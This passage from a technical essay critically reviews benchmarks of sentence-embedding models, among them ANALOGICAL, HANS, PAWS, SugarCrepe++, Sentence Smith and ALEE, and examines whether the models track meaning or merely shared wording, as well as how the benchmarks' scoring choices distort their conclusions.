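The number of entailment questions is also less impressive than it looks, because the 226,128 questions are all the possible pairings of 673 sentence pairs. Each correct answer appears in hundreds of questions, so one awkward list of candidates can make a model get hundreds of questions wrong.

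### Altered copies as equivalents

*ANALOGICAL* drops the four-part form and instead measures the distance between the vectors of two texts. Its thirteen datasets range from pairs of single words to proverbs paired with stories that illustrate them. For three of the datasets, Wijesiriwardene and colleagues took sentences from SNLI, a corpus of sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and deleted, masked or reordered 20% of the words. Each of these three datasets has 100,000 pairs, and every original sentence is counted as analogous to its altered version. Any type of word can be altered, so a deletion can remove "not" as easily as "delicious".

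Wijesiriwardene and colleagues do not describe deletion quite consistently. They define the operation as deleting a consecutive range of tokens, and their schematic example loses two adjacent words out of five, but for the dataset they say only that they deleted 20% of the words at random. The difference matters because losing a run of words usually damages a sentence more than losing the same number of scattered words, as Zhu and de Melo's span deletions suggest.

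They tested eight models without further training: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, LinkBERT, SpanBERT, XLNet, ELECTRA and T5. The first six of these, apart from XLNet, and ELECTRA too, are BERT or close relatives of it. For each sentence they used the vector of the classification token, and they preferred the Mahalanobis distance for comparing vectors:

$$d_M(u,v)=\sqrt{(u-v)^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,(u-v)}$$

Here *C* is the covariance matrix of the dataset, which records how much each dimension varies and how strongly the dimensions vary together. Mahalanobis distance shrinks differences that are common in the data and stretches those that are rare. Suppose two dimensions each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean length, 1.41, but their Mahalanobis lengths are 1.03 and 4.47, because the second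 goes against the usual pattern. The drawback is that directions in which the vectors hardly vary count as much as those in which they vary most, even if they have nothing to do with meaning.

Wijesiriwardene and colleagues averaged the distances over each dataset and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. A small number is a good result for all of the five sets below except negation, where a large number is good.

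| Model | Deletion | Masking | Reordering | Negation | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| BERT | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| LinkBERT | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| XLNet | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| RoBERTa | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| ALBERT | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| SpanBERT | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
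| ELECTRA | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

A bag-of-words encoder would produce much of this. It would place a sentence with words deleted closer to the original than one with words masked, and all eight models do the same. It would also place a sentence with a few words deleted closer to the original than one that says something similar in other words, and in all eight models deletion pairs are closer together than entailment pairs.

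Reordered pairs break the pattern. A bag-of-words encoder would give them a distance of exactly zero, but in seven of the eight models they are the farthest apart of the three kinds of altered pair, and in XLNet they come second to masked pairs. With Euclidean distance, masked pairs are farther apart than reordered ones in RoBERTa and SpanBERT as well as XLNet. But reordered pairs are farther apart than deleted pairs in every model by either measure, so these vectors depend on word order, though not necessarily on who did what to whom.

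Wijesiriwardene and colleagues interpret the same numbers as a weakness and call the reordering set the hardest of the three. This follows from their labels, which count every reordered sentence as equivalent to its original. An encoder that ignored word order would get a perfect score on this set, and a model scores lower if it represents "The guest is serving soup to the cook" as a different event from the original.

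### One operation with two labels

The negation pairs come from a collection of contradictions. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues took sentences containing a negation marker and paired each with a copy that had the marker removed. These pairs count as non-analogous and should be far apart. But removing "not" is also a deletion. If the random draw for the deletion set removes "not" from "The boy is not hitting the football", the resulting pair should be close together, while the same pair in the negation set should be far apart. No model can satisfy both labels, and a good score on one set counts against it on the other.

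The distances between paired sentences show the conflict. In seven models, the average distances for negated and deleted pairs differ by no more than 0.05. In T5, negated pairs are much closer than deleted pairs. In all eight models, a sentence is closer on average to its negation than to a sentence it entails. With Euclidean distance, negated pairs are closer than deleted pairs in every model, and in seven models they are the closest of all thirteen datasets.

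Word counts explain much of this. Removing one word from a twenty-word sentence gives a bag-of-words cosine of √(19/20), or 0.975, against 0.894 for removing a fifth of the words. By this measure, the negated pair should be closer for any sentence longer than five words. The Mahalanobis figures are therefore mildly encouraging, because BERT, LinkBERT and ALBERT place sentences that differ by one negation marker slightly farther apart than captions that differ by a fifth of their words. The comparison is rough, since the sentences come from different sources.

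XLNet has the best negation score, 0.60, but only because nearly all its sentence pairs are far apart on this scale. Its deleted pairs score 0.62, so it puts pairs that differ by a missing "not" slightly closer together than pairs that differ by other missing words.

Closeness is also a poor guide to whether a model can tell two sentences apart. RoBERTa's result for negated pairs is 0.00, tied with T5 for the worst. But in the preprint by Zhu and de Melo, RoBERTa-base picked the correct sentence over five altered copies, including one with "not", 87% of the time. The data and procedures differ, but the two results are compatible because vectors can be very close and still be consistently ranked in the right order.

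### How much the distances can tell

Every row of the full results contains a 0.00 and a 1.00, which suggests that the scores were rescaled separately for each model. The chart files in the published paper confirm this, because they still contain the spreadsheet text with the averages before rescaling. BERT's deletion pairs have an average Mahalanobis distance of 27.7 and RoBERTa's have 25.1, a modest difference, but rescaling turns these averages into 0.36 and 0.00. BERT's zero point is a set of related words at 12.9, while RoBERTa's is the deletion set itself. RoBERTa's 0.00 therefore means only that deletion pairs are its closest pairs among the thirteen datasets, and it doesn't measure how close they are. Scores in the same row can be compared because they belong to one model, but scores in the same column can't.

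None of the datasets consists of unrelated sentences, so there is no measured baseline for "far apart". For the Mahalanobis distance, one can work out roughly what it should be. If *C* comes from the same sentences, two independent draws have an expected squared distance of twice the number of dimensions:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[d_M^2]=2\times 768=1536,\qquad \sqrt{1536}\approx 39.2$$

The unscaled data fit this well. Proverbs and their illustrative stories have averages between 38.9 and 39.1 in five of the eight models, so these models place a proverb no nearer to its own story than to some other text. BERT's averages are 27.7 for deletion, 28.0 for negation, 31.3 for masking, 34.3 for reordering and 36.2 for entailment. Deleted and negated pairs are clearly closer than unrelated pairs. Entailed pairs are only slightly closer, and in ELECTRA, where they average 36.6, they are hardly closer at all.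 By this measure, much of the benchmark is near chance, which the 0-to-1 scale hides.

If each dataset has its own *C*, as the figures suggest, each also has its own unit of length. So a distance of 28 among SNLI sentences is not necessarily equivalent to a distance of 28 in the negation set, even within one model.

The negation set may also be much smaller than its nominal 100,000 pairs. The same group later drew 100,000 sentences at random from the three altered sets, the negation set and the entailment set, then removed duplicates. Only 1,245 of the remaining sentences came from the negation set. If the five sets were equal in size and had few repeats, the negation set would have supplied far more, so it probably contains the same sentences many times.

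The choice of vector is also a concern, because the classification token is a weak summary of a sentence in BERT without further training, as Reimers and Gurevych had already shown. RoBERTa's developers dropped the next-passage task that had trained this vector in BERT. T5 has no classification token, and XLNet's comes at the end of the input instead of the beginning. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues acknowledge that other choices of vector might work better, but they don't explain what they used for T5. If their code took the first vector in each sequence, it would have compared the first words of the sentences for T5 and XLNet, which might explain why XLNet's row looks so unlike the others.

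Masking raises a similar problem. BERT's [MASK] is a single token with a trained vector, but RoBERTa and XLNet spell their mask tokens differently, and T5 uses numbered placeholders for missing spans. Unless the mask is converted for each model, the tokenizers of those three split "[MASK]" into a few meaningless pieces of text. Among XLNet's altered pairs, the masked ones are the farthest apart, at 0.94, possibly because of how the mask is spelled.

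The paper plots its cosine results, but the appendix table headed "Cosine Distance" repeats the Mahalanobis table digit for digit in both the preprint and the published version. The cosine figures are in the spreadsheet text in the chart files. RoBERTa's average cosine distance is 0.001 for deletion and 0.002 for masking, reordering and entailment, and Wijesiriwardene and colleagues call it the best model at nearly every level by this measure. These small distances mean little without a baseline, because any two vectors within a narrow cone have a small cosine distance.

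They acknowledge that the three altered sets are "crude at this time" and suggest replacing nouns and verbs with words of similar meaning. They also note that an average over a whole dataset hides which pairs are difficult, which is a serious limitation for random edits. An average distance of 0.36 could come from an excellent model that puts harmless deletions at 0.2 and destructive ones at 0.5, or from a worse one that puts both kinds at the same distance.

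### One score per model

Wijesiriwardene, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Sentence Analogy Identification and Sentence Structure Encoding*, condensed these results into one number for each model and compared it with how well the model's vectors encode sentence structure. RoBERTa came first, with 0.458, where lower is better. One can rebuild that number from the five columns of the table, in the order deletion, masking, reordering, negation and entailment, with negation turned around so that low is good there too:

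$$\frac{0.00+0.38+0.46+(1-0.00)+0.45}{5}=0.458$$

The same sum reproduces the other seven scores to within rounding. RoBERTa ranks first despite having the worst possible mark for negation, which accounts for nearly half of its total. Its 0.00 for deletion, which comes from the rescaling, makes up for this.

The researchers measured structure with a structural probe, a method by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning. A parser first turns each sentence into a tree in which words that depend on each other are neighbors. The probe is a linear map, trained so that distances between the mapped word vectors match distances in the tree. Better results on new sentences mean that more of the tree can be recovered from the model's vectors. The researchers trained the probe on 80,000 sentences and tested it on 10,000, once with trees of grammatical relations and once with trees of semantic relations,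 such as who performs an action. For each kind of tree, they combined three measures: how well the two sets of distances correlate, how many links the probe recovers, and how often it finds the root.

Across the eight models, the combined score from *ANALOGICAL* had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the grammatical probe and 0.33 with the semantic one. Only the first is statistically significant (p < 0.001, against p = 0.42). Wijesiriwardene and colleagues conclude that identifying sentence analogies is associated with encoding both syntactic and semantic structure, but these results support only the syntactic part.

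The grammatical half is also fragile. Dropping the negation set, which has the conflicting label, and averaging the other four columns lowers the rank correlation from 0.95 to 0.83. Using unscaled distances for the same four sets lowers it to 0.26. T5 then has the shortest distances, although it ranks only sixth on the grammatical probe, and BERT drops to sixth. Unscaled distances are also an imperfect basis for comparing models, but a strong relationship between two abilities should weaken less than this when the units change.

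The semantic correlation is just as unstable in the other direction. It rises from 0.33 to 0.75 without XLNet, which ranks last on the analogy score and second on the semantic probe. The probe also hardly distinguishes the models. Its distance correlation is 0.38 for seven of them and 0.37 for T5, but standardizing the scores puts T5 2.65 standard deviations below the mean. With eight models, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8.

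The probe's sentences raise a further doubt, because about 69% came from the deletion, masking and reordering sets, counting both originals and altered versions. The researchers treated the parsers' trees as correct, but it isn't clear what the correct tree would be for "A man is the guitar", which is missing three words, let alone for a scrambled sentence. A parser produces a tree for such sentences anyway, and the probe learns to reproduce it.

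So the 0.95 figure describes how eight models, most of them closely related, are ordered on one particular scale. It is not good evidence that encoding grammar better makes a model treat equivalent sentences alike. For reordered sentences, one might expect the opposite, since a model that encodes grammar well should distinguish a scrambled sentence from the original.

### Scoring the analogies instead of the models

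Both benchmarks label each pair according to how it was made. In *AnaScore*, Wang, Wang and Lepage (2025) instead try to measure how good each analogy is. Their method applies to four-part analogies and relies on ConceptNet, a large public network of everyday concepts joined by relations such as "part of" and "related to".

For each of the four sentences, the method collects the concepts that ConceptNet links to its words. It removes what A and B have in common, and does the same for C and D, leaving only the words that change. It then lists, for each relation, which concepts disappear and which appear on the way from A to B, and checks whether the same ones do so from C to D. A match counts only if it covers all the content words involved in the change. The final score is

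$$\frac{P}{4}\sum_{x\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\frac{|x_\Delta|}{|\tilde x|}$$

where *P* is the share of relations under which the two changes match, *x̃* is the set of changed words in sentence *x*, and *x*<sub>Δ</sub> is the part of that set that takes part in a match. A score of 1 means that the two changes correspond completely, and 0 means that the method finds no correspondence.

Wang and colleagues applied this and a simpler check to four existing collections. The simpler check looks for analogies in which the same edit to the letters or words turns A into B and C into D. They found no criterion of either kind for 56% of one collection, 55% of another and 39% of a third, but only 4% of the largest. In one puzzling item, "bluffing" is to "scared" as "there" is to "terrified". Its makers had selected it by vector arithmetic, the same sort of calculation as 3CosAdd.

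A score of zero can also mean that ConceptNet lacks the relevant link. In the collection with 4%, one analogy pairs the change from no man riding a bull to a man riding it with the change from men not putting suitcases somewhere to men putting them there. This is a valid negation analogy of the type Zhu and de Melo use, but in this form it scores zero because ConceptNet doesn't connect "no one does it" with "someone does not do it". Wang and colleagues list further limits: the method requires exact matches between concepts, it adds up the meanings of single words, and they did not compare its scores with human judgments. The method also ignores word order because it represents a sentence as a collection of words. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same representation, so the score can't show whether a reordering is harmless.

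Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 analogies to three fairly small language models (Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and DeepSeek-V2) and asked for the fourth sentence. Answers tended to overlap more with the reference answer when the analogy had a higher score, with rank correlations between 0.19 and 0.37. But a model could get a high overlap by repeating C with little or no change, a shortcut much like the one in 3CosAdd, so they also counted how often a model produced the part of D that isn't in the other three sentences. Without examples in the prompt, Llama did this 25% of the time, Gemma 66% and DeepSeek 41%. Ten well-matched examples raised these accuracies to 27%, 69% and 46%. Ten examples with a score of zero lowered Llama to 19% and DeepSeek to 35%, though Gemma rose to 68%. Poorly made analogies can therefore make a benchmark hard to interpret and, when used as prompt examples, reduce the accuracy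 of at least some models.

*StoryAnalogy* (2023) scores an analogy by dividing the similarity of the relations in two stories by the similarity of their characters and objects. A strong analogy in Gentner's sense, with similar relations but different participants, therefore scores high. A sentence and its altered copy have nearly the same participants, so an alteration that preserves the relations scores only about 1, and one that breaks them scores lower. The similarity of sentence embeddings, including those of RoBERTa and SimCSE, agreed fairly well with human scores for participants and for relations, each taken alone, but poorly with the ratio. The embeddings are good at finding texts that are literally alike, such as a sentence and its altered copy.

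Lee and colleagues looked inside more recent models for analogy in the strict sense, using stories. In the middle layers, analogous stories became easier to separate from others, and when a model answered correctly, the tokens of the two stories matched up more closely. The stories had very few words in common, so shared wording can't explain that result.

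## Near-copies with a new meaning against rewordings with the old one

A benchmark built on random edits has no reliable right answers. One solution is to use edits whose effect on meaning someone has checked, and to test two at once. Each test item is a triplet: an original sentence, a paraphrase that shares few words with it, and a near-copy distractor that shares most of its words but means something else. A model that relies on wording should rate the distractor as closer to the original, even though the paraphrase is closer in meaning.

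Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, use a strict form of this test. A model passes a triplet only if the original *a* and the paraphrase *p* are closer to each other than either is to the distractor *d*:

$$\mathrm{dist}(a,p)<\min\{\mathrm{dist}(a,d),\;\mathrm{dist}(p,d)\}$$

The success rate is the share of triplets that pass. If the three distances fell in random order, each pair would be the closest a third of the time, so chance is 33%. Li and colleagues use a looser rule in Sentence Smith. The original only has to be closer to the paraphrase than to the distractor, so chance is 50%.

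In one triplet that Rizwan and colleagues use, the original is "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle" and the distractor is "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building". The table gives the results for an encoder that only counts words and for an invented encoder that passes. The distance between two vectors of length one is √(2 − 2cos), where cos is their cosine similarity.

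| Pair | Word counter: cosine | Distance | Invented encoder: cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and paraphrase | 3/√(10 × 8) = 0.335 | 1.153 | 0.90 | 0.447 |
| Original and distractor | 9/√(10 × 10) = 0.900 | 0.447 | 0.85 | 0.548 |
| Paraphrase and distractor | 3/√(8 × 10) = 0.335 | 1.153 | 0.80 | 0.632 |

The word counter fails and doesn't even place the paraphrase nearer to the original than to the distractor, because the paraphrase contains neither "inside" nor "outside". The invented encoder passes although it gives the distractor a cosine of 0.85 with the original, so the test doesn't require near-copies to be far from the original. If the last cosine in its column were 0.92 instead of 0.80, the encoder would pass the looser rule but fail the strict one.

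### Two forerunners from 2019

Tests in which word overlap suggests the wrong answer are older than the triplet. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) applied the idea to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. They suspected that models had learned to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. This shortcut works well on MNLI, a standard training set, where they counted 2,158 examples that support it and only 261 that contradict it.

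HANS, a test set by McCoy and colleagues, checks whether models take the shortcut of assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. It has 30 templates with 1,000 examples each, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer in half of the templates. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Some templates test two narrower shortcuts. The first is to assume that a sentence entails any unbroken run of its words, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The second is to assume that a sentence entails any complete clause inside it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". McCoy and colleagues used only plausible sentences, so a model couldn't reject a role swap just because the result was implausible, as in "The book read the student".

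BERT, trained on MNLI, got about 84% of MNLI's test questions right. On HANS it answered "entailment" almost regardless of meaning. One type of misleading example pairs "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with "The actor saw the doctor". BERT got 39% of these right, but 0% of the examples that swap subject and object. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS and linguists 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether or not the right answer was "entailment", so the word overlap between sentences probably didn't mislead them.

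McCoy and colleagues think BERT probably could tell subjects from objects, because it did well in other research on making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires that distinction. They think MNLI never taught the model to use this ability. When they added 30,000 training examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI, BERT did very well on new HANS examples. The added examples could also create a new shortcut. In one run they left out passive sentences that entail their active versions but kept those that don't, and BERT then got every example of the omitted kind wrong.

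The PAWS dataset of Zhang and colleagues tests whether a model can tell if two sentences with mostly the same words have the same meaning. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" share every word but differ in meaning. Swapping words mostly produces pairs with different meanings, so the researchers also translated sentences into German and back to get paraphrases that share most of their words.

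| Model | Quora questions | PAWS, trained on Quora only | PAWS, with PAWS examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Recurrent encoder, cosine of two vectors | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT's first score of 33.5% is roughly what it would get by calling every pair a paraphrase. Training on about 12,000 PAWS examples raised its score to 85% without any loss on the ordinary questions. The bag-of-words model learned almost nothing from the same examples. Size alone doesn't explain the gains, because DIIN, which compares two sentences word by word, also improved with only 590,000 parameters against BERT's 100 million or more. Some of what the models learned was specific to the source of the sentences. On one measure, DIIN scored 46 on Wikipedia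 pairs without PAWS training, 70.5 with PAWS examples from Quora, and 92.9 with PAWS examples from Wikipedia.

Later models have done better on this kind of example, but they still use the shortcut. Rizwan and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar titled "Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training". They also cite a 2024 evaluation by Yuan and colleagues as evidence that large language models still take such shortcuts.

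Both datasets test whether a model mistakes sentences with different meanings for paraphrases because they share many words, but do little to test whether it misses paraphrases that share few words. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) covers the second error with paraphrases meant to share as few words as possible. A triplet tests for both errors in one item.

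### Captions and facts as triplets

Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) built the dataset in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* from SugarCrepe, a collection in which each image has a correct caption and a very similar wrong one. SugarCrepe only tests whether a model prefers the correct caption for the image, and it includes no paraphrase to compare with the wrong caption. The researchers therefore had the language model Mistral 7B write a second correct caption in different words. A second copy of Mistral checked that the meaning was the same, and two human experts then corrected the results.

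| Edit that makes the distractor | Triplets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | 1,652 | Timepieces on the wall become timepieces on the ceiling |
| Replace a relation | 1,406 | Parked inside a building becomes parked outside it |
| Replace an attribute | 788 | Open pizza boxes become closed ones |
| Swap attributes | 666 | Brown water from a hydrant becomes water from a brown hydrant |
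| Swap objects | 245 | A child holding a spoon and looking at a cupcake now holds the cupcake |

Dumpala and colleagues left out SugarCrepe's distractors with added objects or attributes, because a reader may need the image to see that such a caption is wrong. The remaining examples can be used with or without the image, and the text-only test applies the same strict success rule that Rizwan and colleagues use. Vision-language models did best when an object was replaced, worse when a relation was replaced, and very badly on swaps. On most subsets the best model scored 10 to 50 percentage points below people. They identify the models' text encoders as the main bottleneck, and found that text-only models also tended to choose the caption with more shared words.

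Rizwan and colleagues ran these captions, without the images, through newer models. They tested two decoders, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also tested two dedicated embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a 12-billion-parameter KaLM model built from Gemma 3. They took two sentence vectors from every layer, one by averaging the token vectors and one from the last token.

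Their second source of triplets is CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts. They drew 5,000 prompts, kept the distractors most similar in wording, and formed 25 triplets from each, or 125,000 in all. In one triplet, the original is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to", and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from".

The two embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, but this is less impressive because a word counter also passes this example. The original shares three of its five words with the paraphrase (cosine 0.6) and two with the distractor (cosine 0.4), while the paraphrase and the distractor share none. Other CounterFact triplets may be harder, and the ordinary decoders failed many of them, but a model can do well by matching names.

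SugarCrepe++ was much harder for the same embedding models. They did best when the distractor changed the main object. They struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as color or size, or a relation, such as who does what to whom or where something is. So training for semantic similarity didn't make these models sensitive to everything that changes a sentence's meaning. Rizwan and colleagues suspect that such training rewards models for using the easiest signal available, which is often an obvious difference in topic.

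In the ordinary decoders, averaged vectors generally beat last-token vectors, most clearly on CounterFact. Rizwan and colleagues attribute this to the last token being more influenced by wording and capturing less sentence-level meaning. The example above may have a simpler explanation. A decoder uses its last vector to predict the next word, so the vectors for "was originally from" and "is originally from" could be close because a place name is likely to follow both.

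### A weak region in the middle

The models failed throughout their networks, though less often in the upper layers. With averaged vectors, success often dipped in the middle layers and recovered later. Instruction-tuned models closely matched their untuned versions until about halfway through the network, then improved faster, but they failed many SugarCrepe++ triplets even in their top layers. In Gemma, changing the instruction before the prompt barely affected success across layers with averaged vectors, but had a larger effect with last-token vectors.

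Rizwan and colleagues call every failure on this test *lexical influence*, but their own further measurements show why the name can mislead. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to recover each input token from its hidden state. Recovery was easy in the early layers, hardest around the middle, easier again later, and then harder near the output. The triplet failures were most common around the middle, where the words were hardest to recover. If a strong record of the exact words caused these failures, they should have been most common where the words were easiest to recover.

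The middle layers were also weak on meaning. The researchers tested every layer on tasks from MTEB, a large benchmark for text embeddings. Classification, retrieval and similarity scores fell in the middle layers and rose again in later ones, although reranking stayed flat and clustering mostly improved with depth. Gemma's middle layers were also worse at picking the right sense of an ambiguous word. The weak region lies about 40% to 60% of the way through the network.

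A vector that separates nothing well will fail two triplets in three by chance, even if it doesn't favor shared words. That could account for part of the dip. The probe can't settle this, because it detects words only if a linear map can recover their input vectors, and the middle layers may store words in another form. Compression doesn't fully explain the dip. In most of the models, the token vectors vary least in the middle layers, but a similar dip appeared in a model with full attention, where their variety stayed roughly constant.

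### When the distractor beats the true summary

Rizwan and colleagues also tested two automatic measures of summary quality. BERTScore uses context-dependent vectors to match each token in one text with the most similar token in another, then averages the similarities. BARTScore uses the average log-probability that a language model assigns to a text given its source. They had another language model write a distractor for each of 500 documents from a summarization benchmark, reusing as many of the document's words as possible but on a completely different subject.

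BERTScore rated the distractor at least as high as the true summary in 64% of cases, and BARTScore did so in 20%. The average BERTScore was 0.691 for the distractors and 0.649 for the true summaries. A true summary compared with itself would score 1, so the researchers must have compared both texts with the full document. This makes the test unusually hard for BERTScore, because a good short summary leaves out most of the document, while the distractor's author was told to use all of its words. The researchers also don't describe any human check that the distractors were about something else. Still, the 64% result is a good reason not to use BERTScore to judge whether a summary is faithful to its source.

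The effect was smaller in a second application, model editing. The researchers changed 2,000 facts in a Llama model with AlphaEdit, which adjusts a model's weights while trying to preserve other knowledge, and then asked about unrelated facts. The model's top answer changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like the edited ones and for 49.3% of prompts worded differently, so most of this side effect did not depend on shared wording.

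### Which edits fool a model, and the puzzle of negation

Sentence Smith edits a graph of a sentence's meaning and can show which kinds of change models miss. Li and colleagues added paraphrases to its output and tested 29 embedding models. In one triplet, the original is "But at the moment it is a complete mystery", the paraphrase is "Currently, it remains an enigma", and the distractor is "But it is not a complete mystery at the moment". The models most often preferred the distractor to the paraphrase when the distractor contained an antonym or a negation.

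In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to more than 275 languages and found that negation was the *easiest* edit to detect. They replaced the paraphrase with a translation. Each model is given triplets made up of an English sentence, an edited version of it and a translation of the unedited sentence, say into Romansh. It passes if it places the translation closer to the unedited English than to the edited one. The table gives the percentage of triplets that models got wrong. The ALEE figures are averages over its 17 models, calculated from their individual scores on three collections of translated texts.

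| Edit | Sentence Smith | ALEE, 200 languages | ALEE, 61 languages | ALEE, 275 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 29 | 16 | 16 | 23 |
| Antonym | 31 | 20 | 17 | 30 |
| Role swap | 21 | 21 | 19 | 29 |
| More general term | 9 | 21 | 17 | 29 |

The overall scores aren't comparable, since ALEE includes many languages that the models handle poorly. Accuracy rose strongly with a language's share of a common training corpus, so some errors must come from misreading the translation rather than missing the edit. The real disagreement is in how the edits rank, and the scoring, the data and the models could each contribute to it.

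Scoring seems the most likely cause. Sentence Smith checks whether the original is closer to a paraphrase than to a distractor, and a distractor that differs from the original by one "not" has a large advantage. ALEE checks whether a third text is closer to the original than to an edited copy, and the third text usually shares few words with either. Suppose a model gives the original a cosine of 0.85 with its paraphrase and 0.90 with its negation, and so fails in Sentence Smith. The same model may pass in ALEE by giving a translation of the original a cosine of 0.88 with the original and 0.80 with the negation. The negation lowers the cosine in both tests, but only Sentence Smith requires it to do so by more than a complete change of wording does.

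The data also differ. Li and colleagues kept only contradictions, which rules out most replacements by a more general term, since "A bird is singing" doesn't contradict "A penguin is singing". The few that remain are probably drastic or garbled changes and so easy to reject, which would explain the 9%. Michail and colleagues discarded only edits that looked too much like entailments, so milder changes could remain.

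Garbling also affects the role swaps. One Sentence Smith distractor changes Thibaut Courtois thwarting Sterling into "Thibaut Sterling" thwarting "Courttois", and a model could reject that for the odd names alone. Two annotators judged 42% and 45% of a sample of distractors less fluent than their originals. ALEE's edits can be garbled too, as in one where a tide "looks at" things. Its manual checks found that at least 99% of sampled edits changed the meaning, but an edit that changes the meaning can also damage the sentence in other ways.

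Only LaBSE, which learned from pairs of translations, was in both tests. Unlike the average in ALEE, it made the most errors on negation in the largest collection, getting 19.3% wrong, slightly more than for any other edit. Another encoder, Nomic Embed, also made the most errors on negation in two of the three collections. The choice of models therefore matters too. The prompt might also matter, because Michail and colleagues told the Qwen models and one version of E5 to represent "every detail" of the text, but several models without that instruction also made the fewest errors on negation. Separating the three causes would require running the same models on the same edited sentences, once against an English paraphrase and once against a translation.

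ALEE adds two results about how much one vector can hold. Accuracy on the largest collection fell by 16% from single sentences to paragraphs, even though each edit changes only one sentence. Qwen models improved with size, from 69% with 0.6 billion parameters to 80% with 8 billion, but LaBSE reached 88% with fewer than 0.6 billion. LaBSE was trained on translations, which is close to what ALEE tests, so its result is stronger evidence about the value of suitable training than about encoders in general.

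### Shared words or shared topic

These failures suggest that embedding models rely on word overlap, but a single vector also has to serve topic search. Someone who searches for "the treatment works" probably wants to see a page saying that it doesn't. Near-copies should be close when compared by topic, and people who rate relatedness agree, as the high ratings for contradictory pairs in SICK showed.

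In *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*, Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) judge encoders by whether their similarity scores reflect shared content. If one sentence says that Emma walked in the park and took photographs, and another says that she walked in the park and admired the flowers, then "Emma walked in the park" should be at least as similar to each of them as they are to each other. Of the 16 encoders they tested, Sentence-BERT met such criteria most consistently, ahead of much larger language models. An encoder can meet these criteria and still place a sentence close to its negation.

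The reply accounts for why the distractor is close to the original, but not for why the paraphrase is farther away. The paraphrase is about the same topic, so a search engine should find it at least as easily as the distractor. The invented encoder in the motorcycle example places both close to the original and still passes the test.

A comparison within Sentence Smith is more direct evidence against the topic explanation. Li and colleagues built one set of triplets from PAWS paraphrases and another from ChatGPT paraphrases, which share far fewer words with their originals. The table shows how often a model placed the original closer to the paraphrase than to the distractor.

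| Model | PAWS paraphrases | ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Komninos (averaged fixed word vectors) | 91% | 33% |
| LaBSE | 97% | 55% |
| sentence-t5-large | 96% | 82% |

In both sets, the paraphrases are on topic and the distractors come from the same rules and filter. The source sentences differ, which may account for some of the drop, but LaBSE's fall from 97% to 55% is hard to explain unless its vectors depend heavily on wording. Sentence-t5-large drops less, which suggests that this dependence isn't inevitable.

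It is less clear whether good search makes this weakness unavoidable. The 29 models' rankings on Sentence Smith and on MTEB, which includes many search tasks, had a correlation of only 0.54. The best of them on MTEB, cde-small-v1, came 19th on Sentence Smith, and the best on Sentence Smith, sentence-t5-large, came 16th on MTEB. But a model can do well on both, as bge-base-en-v1.5 and GIST-Embedding-v0 did by ranking in the top five on each.

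PAWS also offers some evidence that a single vector per sentence can capture word order. On its Wikipedia pairs, the recurrent encoder, which compares two sentences only by the cosine of their vectors, reached 80.8% after training on a large automatically labeled set and then on human labels. The bag-of-words encoder reached 55.6% with the same training. BERT, which processes both sentences together, did better than either, at 91.9%. A search system can use both methods, first comparing vectors to find texts on the topic and then using a model that processes the query and each candidate together to check who did what to whom.

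## Hidden representations of scrambled sentences, layer by layer

Models failed the triplet test most often in their middle layers, but triplets contain only well-formed sentences. Scrambled sentences can show where in a network word order begins to matter. The cosine between a scrambled sentence and its original can't be compared directly across layers, because a cosine of 0.8 can be high in one layer and low in the next. *Representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience, instead compares whole patterns of distances between sentences. It can also compare models whose vectors differ in size, such as BERT and Llama 2.

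### Comparing two tables of distances

A researcher runs the same sentences through two models and takes one vector per sentence from a chosen layer of each. For each model, the researcher makes a table of the distances between every pair of sentence vectors. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, use one minus the correlation between the two vectors as the distance. The researcher then ranks the distances within each table and correlates the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if both models put all pairs in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

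This example uses four sentences: (1) "The cook is serving soup", (2) "The chef is ladling broth", (3) "The dog bit the man" and (4) "A puppy nipped a boy". The distances below are invented.

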